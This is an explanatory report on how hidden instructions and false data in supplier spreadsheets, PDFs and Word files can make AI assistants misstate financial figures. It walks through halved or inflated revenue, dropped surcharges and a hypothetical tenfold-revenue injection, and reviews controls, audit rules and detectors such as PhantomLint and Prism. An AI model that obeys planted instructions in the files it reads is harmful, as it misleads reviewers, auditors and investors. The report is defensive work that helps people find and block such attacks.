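AI systems can now take part in almost every step before management's review. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) gives examples, including AI that matches supplier invoices to purchase orders and an agent that pulls ledger balances, runs the reconciliations and compiles them for review. COSO is a private body whose framework most US public companies use to design their internal controls. Microsoft's accounting skills for Copilot in Excel cover some of the same work.

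Companies seem to be adopting AI tools faster than they are setting rules for them. According to Deloitte's *COSO AI framework internal controls for generative AI*, only 25% of organisations report a fully implemented AI governance programme, and 21% have a mature governance model for AI agents. Deloitte sells advice on the subject, and its figures cover organisations in general rather than finance departments.

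Outside files enter the process mainly at the beginning and near the end. At the beginning, suppliers send invoices and price lists, banks send statements, and carriers send freight data. Near the end, the person drafting the commentary may use an industry report or a market analysis, as in Måløy's example. A false figure from the market analysis contradicts a ledger that is still correct, but one from a price list can end up in the ledger, and every later document will then agree with it.

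### Halved revenue in a worked example

Suppose the three divisions had revenues of $40 million, $35 million and $25 million this quarter, $100 million in total. Costs were $80 million, leaving a profit of $20 million and a profit margin of 20%. Last quarter's revenue was $102 million. An assistant drafts the report from the consolidation workbook and a market analysis that contains hidden instructions. The table shows what a reviewer would find after five different changes to the draft, with amounts in millions of dollars.

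| Change to the draft | Divisions and total | Profit margin | Revenue against last quarter | Comparison with the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 + 35 + 25 = 100 | 20% | 102 to 100, down 2% | Matches |
| All figures halved, including last quarter's | 20 + 17.5 + 12.5 = 50 | 20% | 51 to 50, down 2% | Does not match |
| All of this quarter's figures halved | 20 + 17.5 + 12.5 = 50 | 20% | 102 to 50, down 51% | Does not match |
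| Only this quarter's revenues halved | 20 + 17.5 + 12.5 = 50 | −60% | 102 to 50, down 51% | Does not match |
| All of this quarter's figures raised by 3% | 41.2 + 36.05 + 25.75 = 103 | 20% | 102 to 103, up 1% | Does not match |
| $3 million moved from the first division to the third | 37 + 35 + 28 = 100 | 20% | 102 to 100, down 2% | Total matches, two divisions do not |

An addition check passes in every row. The margin stays the same whenever revenue and costs change by the same factor, because the factor cancels out. With revenue *R* and costs *C*: (½*R* − ½*C*) / ½*R* = (*R* − *C*) / *R*. Each division's share of revenue stays the same for the same reason. The margin reveals the error only if the assistant halves revenue but not costs, which turns a healthy profit into a loss of $30 million.

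A reviewer can catch a halved figure by comparing it with the previous quarter's, but only if the previous figure is right. If the draft has a column for last quarter, a payload like Måløy's could make the assistant halve that figure too, and revenue would still appear to fall by 2%. To catch the error, the reviewer would have to open last quarter's published report, which gives $102 million where the draft has $51 million.

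The 3% increase is harder to spot. It turns a 2% fall in revenue into 1% growth, and few finance teams would ask for an explanation of that, because they commonly investigate only changes above a threshold. Investors would then read that a shrinking business was growing.

A tie-out, in which someone checks each figure against the record it came from, catches all five changes. It has to cover the divisions as well as the total, or it will miss the $3 million that moved between them. The checker also needs the ledger itself, since the assistant may have edited the consolidation workbook. If she gives the job to the same assistant with the same files open, it could follow the hidden instructions again and report that everything matches.

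Checking every number in a long report takes time, so reviewers may check only a sample. If an assistant has halved all 50 figures in a draft, checking any one of them will reveal the problem. If it has changed only one, a reviewer who picks ten figures at random has a 20% chance of finding it. With three changed figures, the chance of finding at least one is about 50%. An attacker who wanted to avoid detection would therefore do better to change one well-chosen figure than all 50. To counter this, the company can always check the figures that matter most to readers, such as revenue, profit and debt, and sample the rest.

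A tie-out also does little to verify sentences without numbers. If a planted note leads the assistant to attribute weak sales to bad weather, the ledger contains nothing to check that claim against. A reviewer who works through the draft figure by figure will not notice a liability that the assistant left out. To find it, she would have to start from the accounting records and check that each important item appears in the draft.

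### When the ledger is wrong too

In March the food company receives packaging that the supplier will not invoice until April. The finance team must record the cost in March, so it enters an estimate, called an accrual. Suppose the analyst asks her assistant to calculate the accrual from the supplier's workbook, and the hidden note makes the assistant leave out the surcharges. A quarter of the annual contract should cost $1.05 million, but she enters $950,000.

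The consolidation workbook takes the false figure from the ledger, and the report takes it from the workbook, so a tie-out finds no difference. Comparison with the previous quarter is also unlikely to reveal the error, because $100,000 is only 0.125% of the company's quarterly costs. The error should become apparent in April, when the supplier's invoice is higher than the accrual, but the quarter will be over by then.

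COSO gives an illustrative case of an accrual that was missed without any attack. An AI process estimated monthly expenses from a supplier's past invoices. When the supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the process stopped recording the expense. The accounting team noticed during its month-end comparison of actual and expected costs, but the omission delayed the close and contributed to an adjustment the following month. The team then added alerts for changes in billing patterns and a requirement that the controller, the manager responsible for the accounts, review the automatic accruals.

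In another of its examples, a company used AI to combine data from several freight carriers, and fuel surcharges disappeared from the cost reports after one carrier changed its data format. The company began to compare the fields it received each night with those it expected. That check would not have helped the analyst, because the surcharges were still in the supplier's file and her assistant left them out of the total. She would have needed to compare the accrual with the contract, or with an earlier invoice for a similar quantity.

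Similarly, if a company converts a foreign sale at a false exchange rate, the ledger and the report will show the same wrong amount unless someone checks the rate itself.

### Recalculation and cell references

COSO advises companies to treat the outputs of generative AI as claims that need validation. The simplest way to validate a total is to recalculate it with ordinary code or a spreadsheet formula. In the packaging contract, the annual cost is volume × (price + surcharge), summed over all products. A formula for this returns $4.2 million regardless of the supplier's note, because formulas do not interpret text in a cell as instructions.

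A program that adds correctly will still return a wrong total if it reads a planted cached value, such as the 92,874 that Liu and colleagues stored beside a formula. It should therefore take its data from the ledger or another trusted record where one exists, or recalculate the workbook's formulas first. If an assistant writes the program after reading the hidden note, it might leave out the surcharges, and the code would then return $3.8 million every time. A formula that a person wrote and checked before the file arrived avoids this.

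COSO also suggests comparing the outputs of several independent AI models, or of a model and a fixed algorithm. The comparison between models can fail if they all receive the same extracted text, as they did in Li's experiment. It would be a better test if one model read the text and another read an image of the page. COSO's confidence thresholds, which send uncertain outputs to a person, can also miss a false price, because a price in clear text gives no reason for low confidence.

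Answers are faster to check when they link to the cells they used, as Claude for Excel's do. If the assistant reports a budget of $1 million and links to a cell that shows $1,000, the reader will see the conflict as soon as she clicks. A link to the false exchange rate in ShiftMag's test would have led to a cell that looked empty, which should also make her suspicious. But links show only what the assistant used, not what it left out. An answer of $3.8 million could link to every base price in the supplier's table, all of them correct, without showing that the surcharges are missing. A reader who checks the links and finds no errors may even trust the answer more.

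COSO recommends requiring citations for all material outputs of AI systems that make forecasts or judgments. For totals, a list of the rows the assistant left out would be at least as useful as links to the rows it included, although hidden instructions might also make that list wrong.

### How well people catch errors

A manager's review adds little protection if she sees only the assistant's answer, and people make mistakes even when they have the source material. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) describes an experiment in which Boston Consulting Group consultants used financial data in a spreadsheet and notes from interviews to recommend which of a company's brands to focus on. The researchers designed the task so that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, would tend to give the wrong answer. Of the consultants who worked without AI, 84.5% reached the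 right conclusion, compared with 60% and 70% in the two groups that used GPT-4.

The participants were trained professionals who had all the evidence, and no one had hidden anything in the files. The experiment measured whether they reached the right decision, not whether they could find a false figure in a summary. It also used GPT-4, which is long out of date. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but that could make users less careful about the mistakes that remain.

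People also miss spreadsheet errors when they are looking for them. In a 1999 experiment by Raymond Panko, students who inspected a workbook alone found 63% of the errors he had put in it, and groups of three found 83%. The students knew they were looking for errors, whereas a manager reviewing a quarterly report may be reading mainly for tone.

How the company defines a review therefore matters. COSO contrasts two ways of using AI to match accounting entries with their supporting documents. In one, management approves the entries using only the AI's output. In the other, an employee redoes the matching for some or all of the entries and records the result. Both companies could say that a human had approved the entries, but only in the second would a person have compared at least some of them with the documents.

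### Certification and internal controls

In the United States, section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each quarterly and annual report. They must state that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no materially untrue statement, that the accounts fairly present the company's position, and that they are responsible for the controls behind the report.

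Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires management to assess the company's internal control over financial reporting every year, and the auditors of larger companies must also give an opinion on it. Section 906 sets criminal penalties for executives who certify a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements, so an executive who did not know about a planted figure would not face them for that error. The company would still have to correct a material error and explain why its controls had missed it.

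US rules define a material weakness as a deficiency in internal controls that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company will not prevent or detect a material misstatement in time. If staff copied revenue figures from an AI assistant into the quarterly report and no one compared them with the ledger, the company might have a material weakness even if every figure so far had been correct.

Under COSO's working definition, a company relies on AI in this part of its controls when management uses an AI system's output as part of its evidence that a control works. The company should then document the prompt, configuration and model version, explain how it chose its samples and resolved exceptions, and keep enough evidence to support the control. If an employee redoes the work independently, the company may need less documentation about the AI.

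COSO also recommends keeping inputs and source references along with prompts and outputs. For an office file, that should include both the original and the extracted text, so an investigator can compare the two after an error.

COSO's guidance is voluntary and mentions prompt injection several times, but doesn't discuss hidden text in workbooks. Its description of security risks includes malicious inputs that can leak data or hijack processes, but doesn't mention false totals. It covers files without instructions more directly, listing "poisoned or manipulated inputs" among the risks of extracting data. A finance team that read only the security risks could miss that.

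### How large an error matters

An error is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99, issued by the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 1999, lets companies use a threshold such as 5% as a first step, but they can't dismiss an error just because it falls below the threshold. A smaller error can be material if it hides a change in a trend or a failure to meet analysts' expectations, turns a loss into a profit, or affects whether the company complies with the terms of a loan.

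The 3% increase in the worked example is below the usual threshold, but it could well be material because it turns a 2% fall in revenue into 1% growth. If the assistant raised only revenue and left costs at $80 million, profit would rise from $20 million to $23 million, an error of 15%.

The packaging accrual is much less likely to matter to investors. The missing $100,000 is 0.5% of the quarter's profit, and the company would probably correct it in the next quarter. It could still matter if the company had met a profit target or a loan condition by less than that amount. Several small errors in the same direction can also add up, so auditors list every error they find that isn't clearly trivial and consider the combined effect.

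### What auditors have to check

An auditor's review of a quarterly report is less thorough than an audit and consists mainly of questioning management and comparing figures. The auditor must also obtain evidence that the quarterly accounts agree with the accounting records, which should expose halved revenue in the accounts. The auditor reads the commentary mainly for conflicts with the accounts, so a false figure about market share or a single product is more likely to survive there.

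The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets auditing standards for US public companies, has a new requirement for electronic information that a company received from outsiders, such as purchase orders and shipping documents. Its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025) explains that auditors must find out where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it. They must also test whether the company modified it, or test the company's controls over handling it. The requirement applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so it first affects calendar-year companies in their 2026 audits.

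Comparing the company's workbook with the supplier's original file could catch an assistant's mistake, but often not a supplier's deception. If the assistant dropped the surcharges while copying the supplier's prices, the comparison would show that they were missing. But it would not expose a false exchange rate that the supplier had put in the original, because both files would contain the same rate. To find that, the auditor would have to question the supplier's file.

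The PCAOB also says it will not object if auditors skip the separate testing when there is no more than a remote possibility that modifications have made the information unreliable. An auditor who did not know that an AI assistant had processed the file might too easily conclude that the possibility is remote. Auditors would be sensible to ask which files an assistant has read or edited when they find out how the company handles its files.

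The PCAOB may issue more specific guidance. Its *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* lists staff guidance on how a company's use of "super intelligence" in financial reporting affects the audit, and on auditors' own use of it, but the staff had not issued this guidance as of November 2026. The PCAOB is also considering changing its standard on fraud, partly to address developments in technology.

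In June 2025, the UK's Financial Reporting Council published guidance on the AI tools that auditors use, not those used by the companies they audit. A change to the UK Corporate Governance Code may affect companies more. For fiscal years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, the code asks boards to declare whether their most important controls, including those over reporting, were effective, though a company can depart from the code if it explains why. A board that makes the declaration will have a reason to ask how the finance team checks figures from an AI assistant.

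### Is quarterly reporting still compulsory?

US public companies still have to report every quarter. According to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting on New Form 10-S*, domestic companies file a Form 10-Q within 40 or 45 days of the end of each of the first three quarters. The annual report covers the fourth.

Quarterly reporting may become optional. In May 2026, the SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) proposed letting companies file semiannual reports on a new Form 10-S instead of quarterly ones. An independent auditor would have to review the half-year accounts but not audit them, according to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies* (2026). The change was still a proposal on 24 November, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) reported criticism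 from a group of professors who think the SEC overstates the benefits and understates the harms.

If a company switched from quarterly to half-yearly reporting, a false figure could stay in public view for longer before readers could compare it with the next report. The outside auditor would review interim accounts once a year instead of three times. But the finance team would have fewer reports to prepare under a tight deadline, and might check each one more carefully.

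### Revenue multiplied by ten

The security company Tenable describes a more dramatic, hypothetical attack in *Why Google's Warning Highlights Critical Risk of AI Context-Injection Attacks*. An outsider sends a calendar invitation with hidden instructions that tell an assistant such as Google's Gemini to multiply the company's revenue by ten whenever anyone asks for it. Executives and finance staff use the assistant to prepare the quarterly report, and the company publishes the false number. Tenable does not demonstrate the attack, and the page ends by promoting a Tenable product that scans for such instructions.

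At the food company, the draft would show revenue of $1 billion instead of $100 million. A tie-out would catch this at the first figure. So would a comparison with last quarter's published $102 million, or the auditor's check against the accounting records. The chief executive would presumably also notice a tenfold rise in revenue. The false figure would reach investors only if all of these people missed it or skipped their checks.

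Asking the assistant again would not expose the false figure, because the hidden instruction applies to every question about revenue. If the assistant also multiplied last quarter's figure, its comparison of the two quarters would look normal.

The same trick could do more harm with a number that no one knows by heart. Suppose a product manager asks the assistant how a new sauce sold in its first month in Canada. The true figure is $80,000, the assistant says $800,000, and the company plans a new production line. The manager has no earlier month to compare it with, and no auditor will check the answer before the company decides. The manager could avoid the mistake by opening the sales record, but Tenable is right that users have little reason to do so when an answer seems legitimate.

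### Decisions with fewer checks

Investors who use AI to read company filings have an advantage because the SEC requires companies to attach machine-readable labels to the figures in their accounts. They can have a program compare the AI's revenue figure with the labelled one. The company supplies the labels too, but a false one would be a misstatement in an official filing, which is riskier for the company than a misleading number format. The labels are less useful for checking the AI's summary of management's commentary on why sales fell or what might go wrong next year, and no one will read all of that commentary in the originals if an assistant summarises a hundred filings in an afternoon.

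A lender has to rely more on documents from the borrower. It can compare the income in the borrower's accounts with tax records, or get transactions directly from the bank instead of accepting an uploaded statement. These checks work because the borrower does not control the second source, whereas two documents from the same borrower could agree and both be false. If an automated system approves the loan without an outside comparison, the lender may discover the error only when the borrower stops paying.

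Company directors seldom have access to the ledger, so they depend on management to check the figures in their board papers, which can run to hundreds of pages. If management uses an AI assistant to write the summary, the finance team can check its figures against the source records before sending it. But if a director has her own AI assistant summarize the papers, no one in finance will see that summary. She could ask the chief financial officer to confirm any figure that would affect her vote.

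Choosing a supplier involves future costs, so the ledger has no entry to check them against. If every quarter is like the one in the worked example, the missing $400,000 is only about 0.5% of the food company's annual profit, so the controls over its financial reports could work perfectly and never catch it. But it is almost 10% of the contract's true cost. If an honest rival had offered $4 million, the company would have chosen the wrong supplier.

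The analyst could recalculate the total from the price table. She could also ask the supplier to confirm in writing that $3.8 million covers the expected volumes and all surcharges. A supplier that planned to charge $4.2 million would then have to correct the figure or give up the extra money.

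## How can a file be screened before an assistant reads it?

The analyst could have found the supplier's note before she asked her assistant anything. Excel's own commands reveal most hidden content, and trying them on one workbook takes a few minutes. Software can check thousands of files, but most of it looks only for hidden content or instructions, so it would miss a false exchange rate in plain view. The most thorough tools compare the text an assistant would receive with what a person sees in the same file.

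### Checks by hand

*How to review a spreadsheet* (Tennent, 2022) describes the basic steps for members of ICAEW, a professional body for chartered accountants. Right-clicking a sheet tab and choosing "Unhide" lists the hidden sheets. "Very hidden" sheets don't appear in that list, but the formula =INFO("NUMFILE") returns the total number of sheets, so if the total is higher than the number of tabs, some sheets are still hidden. The reviewer should close other workbooks first, because the formula counts the sheets in every open file. Selecting the whole sheet and choosing "Unhide" for rows and then for columns reveals any that are hidden.

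To reveal white text, the reviewer selects everything in a copy of the workbook and chooses "Clear Formats", which turns the text black and shows every number in Excel's standard format. Tennent also recommends this for number formats that display nothing. It should reveal the stored value in Li's budget too, because the cell that showed $1,000 would now show 1000000. But dates turn into serial numbers and percentages into decimals, so the reviewer has to compare the copy with the original to see which changes matter.

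The supplier's note would now be black but still far to the right of the price table. Pressing Ctrl+End takes her to the last cell that Excel treats as used. If the table ends in column H and that cell is in column AZ, she should check the columns in between.

Office also has a tool called Document Inspector. According to Microsoft's *Remove hidden data and personal information by inspecting documents, presentations, or workbooks*, the tool can find and delete hidden rows, columns and sheets, comments, document properties, and page headers and footers. It also finds hidden names, links to other workbooks, embedded files and the saved data behind PivotTables, but leaves the user to deal with them.

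Microsoft designed Document Inspector to help people remove private information from a file before sharing it. Someone who has received a file should be careful about deleting what the tool finds, because removing a hidden sheet can change the results of formulas that refer to it, and removing page headers could delete the words "in thousands". The findings can also be vague. In Tennent's example, Document Inspector reported two hidden rows but not where they were.

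Inquire, an add-in that comes with some editions of Excel, can analyze a workbook in a few seconds to several minutes, according to Microsoft. O'Beirne (2013), in *Excel 2013 Spreadsheet Inquire*, found that Inquire listed hidden and very hidden sheets, hidden rows and columns, comments and defined names. It also listed formulas that refer to hidden cells, which helps a reviewer distinguish a forgotten sheet from one that feeds a total. Inquire missed white text, number formats that display nothing, columns too narrow to see, and hidden names. Microsoft may have fixed some of these gaps since 2013.

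Inquire can also compare two workbooks cell by cell. If the analyst still has the supplier's previous price list, the comparison would show her any new text, names or formats, including a note in white.

Neither tool would be likely to find the supplier's note without an earlier version of the file to compare. Microsoft says that Document Inspector can't detect white text on a white background in Word, and doesn't list such text among the things it finds in Excel. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, warns that the tool also misses data in remote rows and columns. Its warning, in *How do we avoid an accidental breach when personal information is hidden* (2025), concerns organisations that publish spreadsheets. The ICO also suggests checking whether a file is larger than expected. That could reveal thousands of forgotten records, but a single sentence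 hardly changes a file's size.

For Word files, *Hidden instructions in the document* recommends setting all the text to the automatic colour and a normal size, and turning on the display of hidden text. These steps would have exposed the white, eight-point payload in Måløy's demonstration. They can miss text on a dark background, where Word's automatic colour is white, and instructions in footnotes or comments. They also don't help to identify an instruction that reads like an ordinary sentence in the report.

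### Reducing a workbook to plain values

The analyst could give the assistant a copy of the file with fewer hiding places instead of searching them all. When Excel saves a sheet in the CSV format, it keeps only the text and values that the cells display, according to Microsoft's *Excel formatting and features that are not transferred to other file formats*. It drops formatting, graphics and other objects, and saves only the active sheet. Because Excel itself produces the text, Li's budget should appear as $1,000, and the recalculated 57,299 should replace the planted cached value of 92,874.

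Converting the spreadsheet to CSV would keep the supplier's note, because it is text in a cell, and the contents of any hidden row, because Excel saves all rows. But a CSV file has no colours or hidden rows, so anyone who opens it can see both. The ICO recommends the conversion for this reason. It protects the analyst only if she reads the CSV file before giving it to the assistant, which would otherwise receive the same instruction.

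The result also depends on which program converts the file. If the analyst copies the cells and pastes them as values, Excel keeps the stored number, and the budget becomes 1,000,000. A Python script that reads cached values would copy the false 92,874 into the CSV file. In both cases the person and the assistant would see the same number, but it might be wrong.

Conversion has other drawbacks. The assistant can't explain how a total was calculated if the formulas are gone, and it may have to work with rounded figures. Microsoft also warns that the euro symbol turns into a question mark, which is awkward when comparing prices in two currencies. Conversion doesn't correct false values either, so the 0.68 exchange rate from ShiftMag's test would pass through unchanged.

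Some companies clean incoming files automatically with a technique called content disarm and reconstruction. The software rebuilds each file from the parts that conform to the format and strips out embedded objects. Li argues that the technique would not stop any of the five attacks in the paper, because the files are valid and contain no malware.

### Rules that flag hidden content

An office file records which sheets, rows and passages are hidden, so a program can find them without opening Excel or Word. Liu and colleagues wrote one rule for each of their 21 mechanisms, and each rule flagged every file they had built with that mechanism. Such rules take little compute and don't depend on the content of the hidden text. They can therefore find a false price as easily as an instruction, but they can't determine why someone hid it.

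A rule is most useful when it looks for something rare. Liu and colleagues ran their rules on ordinary files and found no instances of six of the mechanisms. Ten more appeared in fewer than 2% of the files of the relevant type. The rare mechanisms include hidden sheets and rows, outdated cached values, values underneath merged cells, and number formats that replace a cell's value with fixed text. An alert about one of these may be worth having a person review.

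Each of the other five appeared in 2.75% to 16.5% of files. They include hidden columns, page headers in worksheets, and image descriptions. Other features were even more common. Li found speaker notes in 71% of presentations and footers in 56% of Word documents. A rule that flagged every presentation with speaker notes would flag too many files to be useful.

The 21 rules didn't cover white text. A rule for white text has to compare the text colour with the background colour, because financial tables often have white headings on a dark band. It also has to catch near-white text on a white background, which a person can't see either.

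### Software that looks for instructions

A classifier, such as Meta's PromptGuard, is a model trained to sort text into categories, in this case harmless text and likely prompt injections. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, tested PromptGuard on 2,919 one-page PDFs that they had generated, including invoices, memos and forms. Of these, 973 contained a hidden instruction. PromptGuard received only the extracted text and caught about 25% of those 973 files.

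Thienpreecha and Subramanian also built a hybrid detector that combined the extracted text with information about how the PDF displays it, such as tiny type or positions outside the page. It caught 971 of the 973 malicious files and wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless ones. The hybrid scored 0.960 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed attacks and false alarms. PromptGuard scored 0.390, and a detector that used only the PDF's structure, not its text, scored 0.651.

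The comparison favours the hybrid, which was trained on files from the same generator as the test files. A simpler model based only on word frequencies got a perfect score, but partly because the generator had put the same marker around every payload. Thienpreecha and Subramanian removed these markers before training the hybrid. They also tested it on types of attack left out of its training. When the instruction was spelled out as an acrostic, the hybrid scored the malicious file higher than its harmless counterpart only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A company offered a detector with a 99% success rate should ask whether the test attacks came from the same source as the training data.

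These were PDFs, and there seems to be no comparable test on workbooks. Workbooks probably have the same problem, since a classifier that receives only the extracted words can't distinguish hidden words from visible ones.

A company could instead ask a general-purpose model to scan each file. A ShiftMag article describes a test of this in which the model cleared the workbook after the cell's appearance was changed. An attacker could also word the hidden instructions to influence the scan.

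A hidden false claim, such as "surcharges waived for this contract", would still pass. To catch it, the software has to detect text that the assistant would receive but the analyst can't see.

### Comparing the text with the page

*PhantomLint*, Murray's open-source tool from August 2025, makes this comparison for PDFs and web pages. It first searches the extracted text for passages that resemble typical prompt injections, using a short list of phrases and a model that recognises similar meanings. For each suspicious passage, it makes an image of that part of the page and reads it with optical character recognition (OCR). It raises an alarm if the suspicious words are in the extracted text but not in the image.

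The tool can detect hidden text without information about the hiding method. It found every hidden prompt in 26 test documents, which used white text, tiny text, text outside the page and other methods. It can also avoid flagging a research paper that quotes prompt injections, because the quotations are visible on the page.

Murray ran PhantomLint on 3,257 papers accepted at a machine learning conference, and it raised three false alarms. It also found the hidden prompts in all 113 real documents that contained one, most of them CVs and research papers. But Murray had found many of these documents by searching the web for common phrases, some of which were also on the tool's phrase list, so the test is weak evidence that it can find prompts with unusual wording. The default list is mainly about paper reviews and job applications, so a finance team would have to add other phrases, such as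 requests to leave costs out of a total. Hidden false data would still pass unless it resembled a phrase on the list.

PhantomLint took an average of 68 seconds for each conference paper and 44 seconds for each of the shorter documents. A finance team would also have to convert its workbooks to PDF first. Excel normally leaves hidden sheets and rows out of a PDF, so PhantomLint would miss any instruction hidden there. A clean result would apply only to the PDF, so the team would have to give the assistant the PDF instead of the workbook.

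### How Prism rebuilds the human view

Li's Prism, published in November 2026, works on office files directly and does not look for instructions at all. It works out from the file what a person would see in Word or Excel, and produces that text for the model. Li writes the process as

*C*(*f*) = serialize(order(display(visible(atoms(*f*)))))

where *f* is the file and *C*(*f*) is the reconstructed human view. The steps run from the innermost bracket outwards.

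1. **Collect the content.** Prism gathers the cells, pieces of text and text boxes from all the relevant parts of the file, including the footers and footnotes that some extractors skip.
2. **Remove what is invisible.** It drops hidden sheets, rows and text. It also drops white text on a white page but keeps white text on a coloured background. If a Word file stores two versions of a passage for different versions of Office, Prism keeps only the one that Office would show.
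3. **Apply the display rules.** It calculates how each number would look on screen, so the stored 1,000,000 in the budget becomes 1,000.
4. **Put the content in order.** It follows the order in the file where the OOXML standard defines one. In Word, it treats text boxes at nearly the same height as one line and reads them from left to right.
5. **Write out the text.** It joins the remaining pieces into a single text for the model.

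The standard leaves some things to the program that displays the file, such as where lines break and which objects overlap. Li describes a contract with the sentence "the contract is valid" and a separate text box containing the word "not". Depending on the program, the box may or may not appear between "is" and "valid". For such cases, Prism renders the page in two programs, LibreOffice and Apple's Quick Look, and has a vision model read both images. Prism uses the resulting order if the two readings agree and marks the passage as ambiguous if they differ.

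Prism uses these images only for layout and always takes numbers and visibility from the file, because a display program can have bugs. One of the two programs misread the number format in Li's budget.

Prism recovered what a human reader would see in all five of Li's original attacks and in all 28 further documents that had misled three language models every time. When given Prism's text, the same models never gave a false answer about those documents. Li also tested slide layouts, and Prism found the correct reading order in all 14 that had a single clear one, including eight attacks.

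The first stage takes about 0.5 milliseconds per file, or 1.3 milliseconds for a spreadsheet, while rendering takes about 12 seconds. In Li's collection of real files, only about 4% of spreadsheets contained a text box or drawing that might need rendering. For 10,000 workbooks, the first stage would take about 13 seconds and the rendering about 80 minutes. Presentations are much slower to screen, since 99% of them have several text boxes.

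Prism doesn't yet cover chart text or page headers in Excel, and its first stage doesn't cover text on slides. Text in half-point type got past that stage, and Li has not yet tested whether the image-based stage would catch it. Li describes the rule for white text in terms of Word documents, so it is less certain that Prism would remove the supplier's note from a worksheet. The tests also did not include planted cached values, and Prism might pass on the false 92,874 unless it recalculated the formula. Only Li seems to have published a test of Prism.

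A company can use Prism to replace its extractor or to check the extractor's output. If Prism replaces the extractor, the assistant receives only what a person would see, and no one has to deal with alarms. But the assistant also loses legitimate hidden content, such as a lookup table or a comment that explains an exchange rate. If Prism only checks the output, the assistant keeps this content, and Prism reports any hidden text, missing text, changed numbers or changed order. Someone then has to decide which reports matter.

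### How common hidden content is in ordinary files

The number of alarms depends mostly on ordinary files, because they far outnumber malicious ones. Li, and separately Liu and colleagues, counted how many ordinary files contain features attackers could use, and their results look inconsistent at first.

| | Li | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets examined | 917 | 2,000 |
| Source of the spreadsheets | A public research collection and national open-data websites | Sheetpedia, a public collection of spreadsheets |
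| Number formats that change the value shown | 7% | Each type under 2% |
| Hidden sheets | 6% | Under 2% |
| Files of any type with at least one feature | Not reported | 17.5% of 4,263 |

The two teams counted different number formats. Li included any format that makes the displayed value materially different from the stored one. Most of these were scaling formats, such as those that show figures in thousands. Liu and colleagues looked for formats that display fixed text or nothing, whatever number the cell contains. Far more people have a reason to show figures in thousands than to replace a number with fixed text.

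The difference in hidden sheets probably comes from the choice of files, since government statisticians may hide sheets more often than the people whose workbooks are in Sheetpedia. Definitions don't explain it. Liu and colleagues counted "very hidden" sheets separately, but hidden and "very hidden" sheets together still come to less than 4%.

The 17.5% covers all 21 mechanisms in Excel, Word and PowerPoint files, so it can't be compared with the figures for spreadsheets alone. Liu and colleagues also chose the number of files of each type, and a different mix would have changed the percentage. None of these samples consists of files that suppliers send to finance departments, and figures in thousands may be even more common in those files.

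### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a company receives 10,000 workbooks in a year and 10 of them are malicious. The number 10 is invented, and the true number could well be zero. The company's rule flags every workbook with a number format that changes the displayed value, and all 10 malicious workbooks happen to have one. At Li's rate of 7%, the rule also flags about 700 of the 9,990 harmless workbooks, so only one alarm in 71 is real. If a person needs five minutes to check each alarm, finding the 10 files takes about 59 hours, and the reviewer may lose concentration long before the end.

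The company would get fewer than 200 false alarms if it flagged only one of the rare formats that Liu and colleagues looked for, but this narrower rule would miss Li's budget, which uses an ordinary scaling format. A better option is to keep the broad rule and add a second test, such as whether "in thousands" appears in a heading near the figures. A program could clear many harmless files this way, although an attacker could add the same heading in white text.

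A classifier's alarms are also less reliable when malicious files are rare. In the test by Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 93% of the hybrid detector's alarms were correct, but a third of the test files were malicious. The detector wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless files. At that rate, a set of 10,000 files with 10 malicious ones would produce about 400 false alarms, and only about 2% of all alarms would be correct. PhantomLint's false-alarm rate of about 0.09% would produce only nine, but Murray measured that rate on research papers, and it applies only to files with suspicious wording.

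Li ran Prism's checking mode on 193 harmless files, and it flagged five (2.6%). Three were presentations and two were Word documents, and some of them did contain text that a reader would not see. Prism flagged none of the 56 spreadsheets, but that sample is too small to rule out a substantial rate of false alarms. If Prism flagged 5% of harmless spreadsheets, there would still be about a 6% chance that it flagged none in a sample of 56. A 5% rate would give the company about 500 false alarms from its 10,000 workbooks.

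There is another reason to expect more alarms in practice. By Li's count, 7% of ordinary spreadsheets display a number that differs materially from the stored one, and most extractors pass on the stored number. Prism is supposed to report that mismatch, so 56 typical spreadsheets should have produced about four alarms. The test files may not have been typical, since they came from a software project that uses them to test its code. A company can get a better estimate by running any tool it is considering on a few hundred of its own past files.

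### An order of checks for a finance team

Checking a workbook by hand makes sense for a $4 million contract but not for each of 10,000 invoices. For an important file from outside the company, the steps below start with the quickest checks and leave the original unchanged.

1. **Keep the file out of any folder the assistant can search.** In Måløy's demonstration, Copilot found the malicious document in OneDrive although the user had not attached it.
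2. **Open the file in Excel, recalculate it and save a copy.** This should replace planted cached values, which all eight spreadsheet tools passed on in the tests by Liu and colleagues. Tennent points out that a workbook may be set to recalculate only on request, and =INFO("RECALC") shows whether it is.
3. **Look for hidden sheets, rows, columns and names.** Most extractors pass on hidden cells. Inquire gives their locations and Document Inspector finds hidden names, so it is worth running both. The reviewer should pay most attention to hidden cells that feed a total.
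4. **Clear the formats on a second copy and compare the main figures.** This reveals white text, which neither tool reliably finds, and scaled numbers, which misled the products in 88% of Li's trials.
5. **Save the sheets that the assistant needs as CSV files, and read them before passing them on.** This leaves out comments, properties and all the other sheets. If the assistant needs the formulas, the reviewer can give it the checked workbook instead.
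6. **Compare prices, exchange rates and units with a source that the sender doesn't control.** None of the earlier steps would catch ShiftMag's exchange rate if the supplier had printed it in black.

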